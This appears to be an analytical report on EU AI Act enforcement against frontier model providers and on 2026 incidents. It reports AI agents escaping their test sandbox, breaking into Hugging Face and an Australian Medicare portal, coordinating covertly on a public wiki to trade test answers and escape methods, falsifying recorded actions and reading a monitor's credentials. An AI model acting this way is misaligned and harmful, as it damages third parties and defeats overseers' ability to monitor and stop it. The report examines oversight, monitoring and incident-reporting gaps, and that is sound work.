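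Article 93 lets the European Commission require changes from providers. The Commission's *Article 93* text uses the word "request", but a provider that ignores a request can face a fine. Before requiring a provider to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated cause for concern. Oddly, the condition is looser for restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence before it upheld a recall.

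The Commission can request measures to make a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and appointing a representative in the EU, but not with Article 55. If a provider failed to monitor its model, the Commission could fine it for the infringement, but it would apparently need to complete an evaluation before it could order better monitoring as a mitigation measure.

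Article 93 sets no time limits, whereas the high-risk rules have a 15-working-day limit. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases in which a company agrees to change its conduct without a formal finding that it broke the law. Binding commitments could fix a problem much sooner than a contested order would, provided they are specific enough to check.

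In an emergency, Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a first indication that the provider has infringed the Act. The regulation sets no waiting period for such an order.

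Interim measures are the nearest thing to an emergency brake in the EU's rules for models, but they would not cover a dangerous model whose provider appears to have followed every rule. A provider might also challenge an order for interim measures in court, because Articles 92 and 101, on which the Commission based the regulation, do not mention them.

Fines come last, and the European Commission's *Article 101* text caps them at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to supply information, refuses access to its model or ignores a requested measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access, but the current text applies the same 3% to all of these violations. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion.

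Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can see the evidence against it and can later ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

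Christoph looks for a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. A fine might make providers more careful, but it would do very little about a model that is already causing harm.

### Testing a model or watching it in use

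The implementing regulation provides for broad evaluation access, meaning what an outside tester may use or inspect. Article 2 lists six kinds of access but does not define them, so their exact scope is open to interpretation.

| Kind of access | What a tester could do with it | Whether it could show how customers use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send the model prompts and study its answers | No |
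| Internal access | Use the versions and tools available to the provider's staff | Possibly, if those tools display customer activity |
| Source code | Read the software behind the model | No, though it could show what monitoring the provider has built |
| Model weights | Examine the trained model directly or run a copy | No |
| Hosting infrastructure | Inspect the computers and software that run the model | Possibly, because customers' requests pass through them |
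| System state during an interaction | Inspect and change what happens inside the system while the model responds | Probably only for the tester's own interaction |

The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can specify the speed and capacity its testers need. These rules are useful because a tester restricted to a slow public chatbot could easily miss what an agent does over several hundred steps.

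Article 2 also lets the Commission have the provider switch off any logging of the testers' activity. This is sensible because a company that could read the test questions might adjust its model to them. The provision also suggests that the drafters had in mind testers working with the model separately, rather than inspectors watching customers' traffic.

Most of this access therefore amounts to testing on request. The tester examines the model at a time the Commission chooses, and learns what the model can do rather than what it has been doing. That is enough for some dangers. For example, a good test may reveal more about whether a model can help design a pathogen than months of watching ordinary conversations would. A test is much less useful for finding out whether criminals have already discovered a way around the safeguards, or whether an agent behaves differently inside a customer's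 network.

Article 14 comes closer to runtime oversight because its fourth paragraph covers "real or near real-time information" that a provider shares through an API or similar means. The Commission decides how this information is shared and for how long, and may first invite the provider to suggest another method. The article otherwise deals mainly with practical matters such as electronic signatures and files containing viruses.

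Officials could use such a feed to monitor a model while it runs. For example, they might receive hourly counts of blocked cyberattack requests, or an alert whenever an agent tried to leave its permitted environment. But Article 14 does not create a separate right to demand a feed. The Commission would presumably have to justify the demand under Article 91 or 92, as a request for information it needs to assess compliance or as part of an evaluation. The paragraph does not specify what the feed should contain, and a stream of customers' conversations would raise serious privacy problems.

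The Commission would also have no direct way to stop an AI system it saw causing harm. If officials noticed an agent attacking a hospital's network, they would have to call the provider or prepare a decision ordering interim measures. The provider could cut off the agent in the meantime, so the speed of the response would still depend on the provider's monitoring.

### The first requests, August 2026

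Until August 2026, the Commission could inspect a model only if the company agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 Cyber while still relying on voluntary access.

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler says the requests were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions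 about Article 55.

Reports differ somewhat on the scale of the requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv, which interviewed the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, but that only some developers of the "most advanced" models received questions about security and safety.

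Euractiv's more detailed account suggests that the exercise involved less safety supervision than it first appeared. Many developers had published little or nothing about their training data, and the Commission contacted those that had not filled in the required form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. This is routine enforcement of documentation duties and has little bearing on what a model does after release.

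The safety questions were more relevant to deployed models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission asked how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after its public release. She did not name the recipients, and said that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

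The Code's commitments on evaluators and monitoring are rather loose, so detailed answers to the questions about them could show the AI Office which providers do the least. A provider that relies on user complaints would appear to do less than one that analyses its model's traffic every day. But asking how a company monitors use would only give the Commission a description of the monitoring. It would need to ask for the underlying records to learn what the company had found.

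Commission officials seem comfortable with this division of labour, in which companies monitor their own models and the regulator checks that they do. Speaking about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, one official stressed the importance of "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers", according to a report on Euronext.

On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying she was ready to take every step necessary to make companies meet their obligations. The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about specific incidents.

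### Who checks the providers' declarations

In November 2026, several AI policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises their complaint that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests by using its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

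The description of the duties is largely accurate. A provider runs its own evaluations or hires the evaluators, estimates the risks, judges whether they are acceptable, chooses how to monitor the model and writes the report. The AI Office also relies heavily on the provider's figures for training compute, which normally determine whether Article 55 applies.

The Commission has strong means of checking a provider's evaluations. With model weights and employee-level access, its testers could rerun them and compare the results. Its power over models is in one respect wider than a national regulator's power over high-risk systems, because Article 92 does not make access to source code a last resort.

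The European Commission can act before a provider admits a violation. It has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The 60-member scientific panel can raise its own alerts. An employee who knows that a published test result is false could give the AI Office the evidence it needs to begin an evaluation.

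Staffing is a more immediate limit than legal authority. Stan's count of 36 people in the evaluation unit is close to other counts from 2026. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández cites Virkkunen's figure of more than 40 people in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In July, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance, and the rest in four other teams.

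Soares reports that the Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, but that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) made this sound more certain, describing the Office as expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. According to Christoph, a report by Pour Demain, one of the organisations behind the November letter, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

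A small team can still evaluate a few models well. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. This seems a better use of 38 people than spreading them across every company that received a copyright question. Touzet also expected the first three to six months of enforcement to influence how the rules are enforced for years.

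The Commission also faces political pressure against strict enforcement. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading model providers are American, so a recall or a large fine would probably provoke a similar response. That gives the Commission a reason to prefer dialogue even if dialogue is not working.

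By late November, the only publicly known enforcement steps were requests for information. Three months is a short time to judge a regulator, and such requests are a reasonable first step. But the Commission's power to verify declarations will do little to discourage careless or false ones unless providers expect it to verify some of them.

Claims about monitoring would be harder to verify than test results. If a provider told the Commission that it detects nearly all attempts to use its model for hacking, testers could send disguised attack requests through ordinary customer accounts and count how many the provider caught. They would have to leave the provider's logging on, since a monitor cannot flag unrecorded activity, and the provider must not know which accounts belong to the testers. They would also need recent usage data to make their requests resemble real attacks. The Commission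 could seek that data under Article 91 or arrange a temporary feed under the implementing regulation, but Virkkunen mentioned neither when describing the August requests.

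## The Hugging Face breach: an unreleased model causes harm during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts that model's share at about 95 percent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

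The agents obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts.

The research model was unreleased, so rules tied to release gave nobody outside OpenAI a reason to examine it. It also had no customers who might complain. OpenAI's monitoring was the only oversight until the agents reached somebody else's servers.

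### Eleven days from escape to alert

OpenAI reconstructed most of this sequence in a technical report on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an evaluation | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage | OpenAI's incident responders |
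| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises another alert, and OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation runs | OpenAI, which does not yet see the connection |
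| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and blocks the evaluation from running at all | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | The public |

The tool's alert on 19 July came six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended and concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own research network, which the agents had gone on to attack. Based on the evidence OpenAI has published, none of its monitors detected the attack on Hugging Face.

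On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the breach to its own agents. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have identified the source without OpenAI's help. By then it had also gone to the FBI, The Decoder reports.

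Hugging Face did better with less information. Its AI-assisted detection system connected the warning signs, and its analysis agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. It first tried commercial models for this work, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack logs, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

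Hugging Face could lock the agents out but not shut them down, because they were running on OpenAI's machines. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, so the attack was winding down before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, but later found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

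OpenAI's response to the earlier warnings is harder to excuse than the late alert. On 27 June, its staff correctly traced suspicious activity to agents that were exchanging messages and moving through the network without permission, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the second alert, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing within two days. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen agents using one in May.

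OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post from the same day, says "should have" instead.

### The monitors that did not run

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. A second model can read this text and flag signs of cheating or unauthorised access, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but not these evaluations.

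The company found that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have come by about 10 July, nine days earlier than the actual one.

This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour involved while it was investigating the incident. A monitor designed in June, without that hindsight, might have missed more. On the other hand, the agents were often frank about the attack, so a monitor would not have needed much subtlety to flag it. One agent's reasoning described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", and some others declined to take part because they considered it unethical.

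It is less certain whether the page would have led anyone to stop the evaluation, because the June alert also reached a person and the work continued.

OpenAI removed some safeguards because the evaluation measured the most a model could do, and a filter that blocked hacking would have spoiled the result. A monitor that only read the agents' reasoning and alerted staff would not have interfered with the test, so OpenAI could have used one.

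OpenAI supervised its commercial products more closely than the system its own researchers were using, and the commercial safeguards might have prevented much of the trouble. In tests after the incident, the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer from its coding product would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

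Reasoning monitors also have limits. METR estimated that agents had falsified some recorded actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though every case it found was small and easy to spot. The agents read stored credentials for the tool that had raised the alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Keeping a monitor, its records and the agents it watches on the same network would be unwise.

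### A rule for pausing

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its stronger Astra-class models, the rule covers every workload in which they have tools.

The monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity appearing. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. If these targets were met, an agent would have about an hour at most before being paused. The Next Web reports that much of the damage at Hugging Face happened within 13 hours, so a pause within an hour would have made a real difference.

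The new rule also requires staff to justify letting an evaluation continue. In June they needed a reason to stop the evaluation and did not think they had one. The procedural change is modest, but it directly addresses the mistake of 27 June.

Other measures were not yet in place in August. OpenAI was building tools to halt evaluations across the company and to end them if nobody answered a page, and it eventually aimed to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. It also planned to specify who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it. Meanwhile, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

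These are internal rules, which OpenAI can tighten or relax as it sees fit. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices, but no outside body has publicly confirmed that the new monitors work or that staff follow the pause rule.

### Six days on site

The main outside check on the incident came from two nonprofits: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. The original plan was a two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 August after they questioned how it had assembled the data, and again on 15 August to give them a fuller dataset.

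The material they received included about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR took no payment, but it accepted credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

OpenAI limited the outside reviewers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly every transcript they read was from 7 July or later. The earlier episodes in training were out of scope, as were the later attack on OpenAI's network, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. The seven questions the reviewers answered were about the agents' behaviour. They did not cover the decision of 27 June or the missing monitors, so the public has only OpenAI's account of both.

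OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the terms, and it limited the researchers to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

The researchers acknowledged that they had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. They found no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They also wrote that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting. They stood by their conclusions despite these difficulties.

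The arrangement soon drew criticism. In a letter, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited press reports that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. Representative Greg Casar objected in another letter that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the evidence.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the terms made an independent investigation impossible. He compared the situation to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The article also covered a message board that OpenAI's agents had run on a German wiki and that the company had apparently chosen not to disclose.

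The comparison to wreckage is partly fair. OpenAI told METR that replacing the affected service on 6 July had erased the agents' earlier messages, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI writes in its technical report that it preserved the old service's storage, so some of the earlier evidence may still exist, though METR could not look for it.

The researchers called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI for answering their requests. They received more data when they asked for it, and they published findings that embarrassed the company, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. So their account of how the agents behaved deserves a fair amount of trust, but it is a poor basis for judging how OpenAI supervised the agents, because OpenAI had left that question out of the exercise.

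Several proposals would let outsiders, rather than the company, choose which questions to ask. Arnold and Llerena, two commentators quoted by Common Dreams, want a US federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes without needing an airline's consent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, which may also bring out some evidence.

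The EU's AI Office already has powers to demand information and inspect models, but it can use those powers here only if the AI Act applies.

### The research exemption

Article 2 of the Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes the exception for scientific research from the one for product-oriented research, and argues that in many cases the Act does not account for how AI researchers work.

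Read literally, the second exemption closely fits an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued it puts testing outside the Act's reach. The Next Web points to a related gap, which is that the duties for models with systemic risk apply once a provider places the model on the market, and OpenAI never did that with the research model.

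The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for temporary trials that a provider runs outside a laboratory to gather data and check that a system meets the rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were operating on the internet, but nobody planned the attack as such a trial, so the argument that this exclusion applies looks weak.

The argument for applying the Act is that the incidents could count as a failure of the company's risk assessment during internal research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg this, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Article 55 gives the argument some support because its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's development. That part of the duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

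OpenAI could reply that the duty covers only the development of models that reach the market, which is a reasonable argument for the research model.

The exemption for testing applies less clearly to GPT-5.6 Sol, because it ends once a model is on the market. If OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU by early July, its tests of Sol were not exempt on that ground. Sol powered only about 5 percent of the agents, but OpenAI reports that those agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A case about how OpenAI assessed and contained Sol would be narrower than one about the whole incident, but probably easier to win.

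Internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model, raises a slightly different problem. A company might never sell a model and still use it every day to write code or produce training data for other models. According to Recital 97 of the Act, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Each side can cite this recital, since recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties themselves.

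The facts about internal use are also incomplete. METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's research model would have contributed to commercial models, for instance by generating their training data. Such a contribution would make it harder for OpenAI to say the model had no connection with the market.

The timing could also complicate enforcement. Soares notes that the breach came weeks before the Commission could enforce the duties, although they had applied since the previous year. OpenAI might argue that the Commission cannot punish a failure that happened in July. The Commission could answer that the duty already existed, or focus on any weaknesses that continued into August.

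Even if the tests were completely exempt from the AI Act, the research would still have to comply with other EU legislation, such as the rules on data protection.

### From private briefings to a possible investigation

Anthropic faces much the same legal question. At the end of July it disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Whether it has the same difficulty as OpenAI has with Sol depends on which of those models were already on sale.

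According to a report on Euronext, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents privately before going public, and that the officials would consider a more formal follow-up. These private disclosures do not settle whether the law required the companies to report.

According to Borak, the general requests for information in August followed hacking incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission was evidently willing to ask this question about testing despite the exemption.

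On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported requests about the incidents themselves. Constantin relays that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen spoke about enforcement in Dublin the same day without naming either company.

In November the Commission asked further questions, Uuk writes, citing the news outlet Rapporteur. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This may be the most useful question, because OpenAI's main remedy depends on models continuing to write down what they intend to do.

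The Commission still needed to ask for the number of incidents four months after the first disclosure, which is a little surprising. Either the earlier answers were incomplete or the companies had found more cases since then.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that a spokesperson had confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

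Opening proceedings would be a more serious step than asking questions, because proceedings can end in a fine. It would also give the companies a stronger reason to contest the Act's reach. If the Commission opens proceedings in December, it will do so about five months after the intrusion, which lasted two and a half days.

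## Two late discoveries and the duty to report incidents

Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days and disclosed the breach the same week. Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents began earlier but became public much later. Outside researchers found one of them by searching the web. OpenAI found the other while reviewing old test and training runs, then took about another month to notify the government that its agent had entered one of the government's servers.

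### Thousands of posts on a dormant wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 names that agents had given themselves. The agents swapped test answers and ways to escape an environment that OpenAI had designed to keep them from posting online. Published counts range from 15,000 edits to 18,000 posts, and the activity lasted between six weeks and two months.

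*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) describes how the breakout surfaced. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned researcher, were searching the open web in late August for signs of unauthorised agents. Nobody had tipped them off. Reuters published the findings on 4 September and OpenAI confirmed them the next day.

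Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The title of Stan's article is a little too strong, because somebody inside the company had evidently noticed. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't quite answer the claim about executives. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer.

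Volunteers soon found more sites. Fortune (2026) lists a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and several text-sharing sites where agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about one task on Iowa cancer statistics. Agents had also requested one Vanderbilt University web page tens of thousands of times, and these requests left their database queries and one user's access key in a public log.

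### A Medicare server and a tip-off inbox

On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to the portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

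The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and compared the portal's defences to a fence that wasn't very high.

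| | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Spring 2026, for six weeks to two months | 19 June 2026 |
| OpenAI becomes aware | Weeks before 4 September | By 12 August |
| Outsiders discover it | Late August | Not before OpenAI's notice |
| Notice to an authority | By 7 September; exact date undisclosed | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 4 September, by Reuters | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |

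OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

Even then, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later and said OpenAI had taken "way too long". An inquiry will examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies missed the intrusion. OpenAI caused most of the delay,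 but the government was also slow, taking nine days to pass a warning from one of its inboxes to the people in charge of cyber security.

### Four laws and a code

Four laws in the EU and the United States require AI companies to report some incidents. One of them, the EU AI Act, sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for models with systemic risk. The EU's Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that have signed it.

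| Source of the duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely causal link to the system | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
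| Code of Practice (signatories to its safety chapter) | A serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 5 days from awareness for the breach, 15 for the harm; 2 for the most severe incidents | As under Article 55 |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a public safety authority in the 24-hour case |
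| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The same, with an identical definition | 72 hours in New York | State agencies |

Under Article 73, a provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report and add the rest later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The duty to report is due to start when the other high-risk rules do, so no provider has had to comply with it yet.

The two-day and 15-day limits for models come from the Code, although Nolan attributes them to Article 55 itself. Meta has not signed the Code, so it has no fixed deadline and only has to report without "undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission published a reporting template for these incidents in November 2025 and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

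The three state laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to produce it, and the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

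### Which laws cover the wiki and the Hugging Face breach

Article 73 would not cover either incident even if it were already in force. It applies to high-risk systems, and the listed high-risk uses include neither an agent's cheating on its test questions nor its attempting a hacking exercise.

It is unclear whether Article 55 requires the wiki incident to be reported. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so neither the five-day nor the 15-day limit obviously applies. An incident monitor run by the OECD classified the episode as harm to property. But its AI-written summary, in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), wrongly dates the events to 2024, so the label deserves little weight. EU law also requires the harm to property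 to be serious. Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, that would depend partly on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is, and a little-used site that keeps its edit history would rank low on both.

OpenAI filed a report anyway. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that it had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Neither side has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks, so if the 15-day limit did apply, the report could have been late.

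After the wiki story broke, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* seems fair both in objecting that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the Code of Practice, and in conceding that the Code has no clear category for this case.

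The Hugging Face breach fits the EU rules better. The agents took credentials and private code from another company, which is much closer to a serious cybersecurity breach than posting on a wiki. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office before going public on 21 July. Its staff had connected the agents to the breach only the day before, so it reported well within the five-day limit.

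OpenAI could still have argued that it owed no report for an unreleased research model, though the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens that argument. If a similar breach involved only unreleased models, the company would have a much better legal case for not reporting it.

The state laws probably do not cover the breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the laws' wording closely in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply. That category excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to provoke. Arnold and Llerena accept that OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion arguably does not apply. They are less sure that the agents' behavior was deceptive,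 since the agents may simply have used every available means to solve their task.

METR later found that agents had falsified some recorded actions in small ways, which makes it somewhat easier to argue that there was deception. The requirement that catastrophic risk increased remains a serious obstacle. Arnold and Llerena consider it the hardest condition to satisfy, because stealing test answers is far from causing mass casualties, and one could argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little.

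The wiki's agents were openly trading ways around OpenAI's restrictions, so the case meets some of these conditions more easily. But they did so mostly to do better on tests, which makes a link to catastrophe even harder to show. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

### Deadlines that start with awareness

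The fixed deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident or discovers it. The Medicare case gives a rough idea of how much such a deadline can achieve. Suppose the Code's five-day limit had applied and OpenAI had to notify Services Australia directly. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, the email would have been due on 17 August, 24 days before it arrived. But no reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, because they passed before the first known record of the incident at OpenAI.

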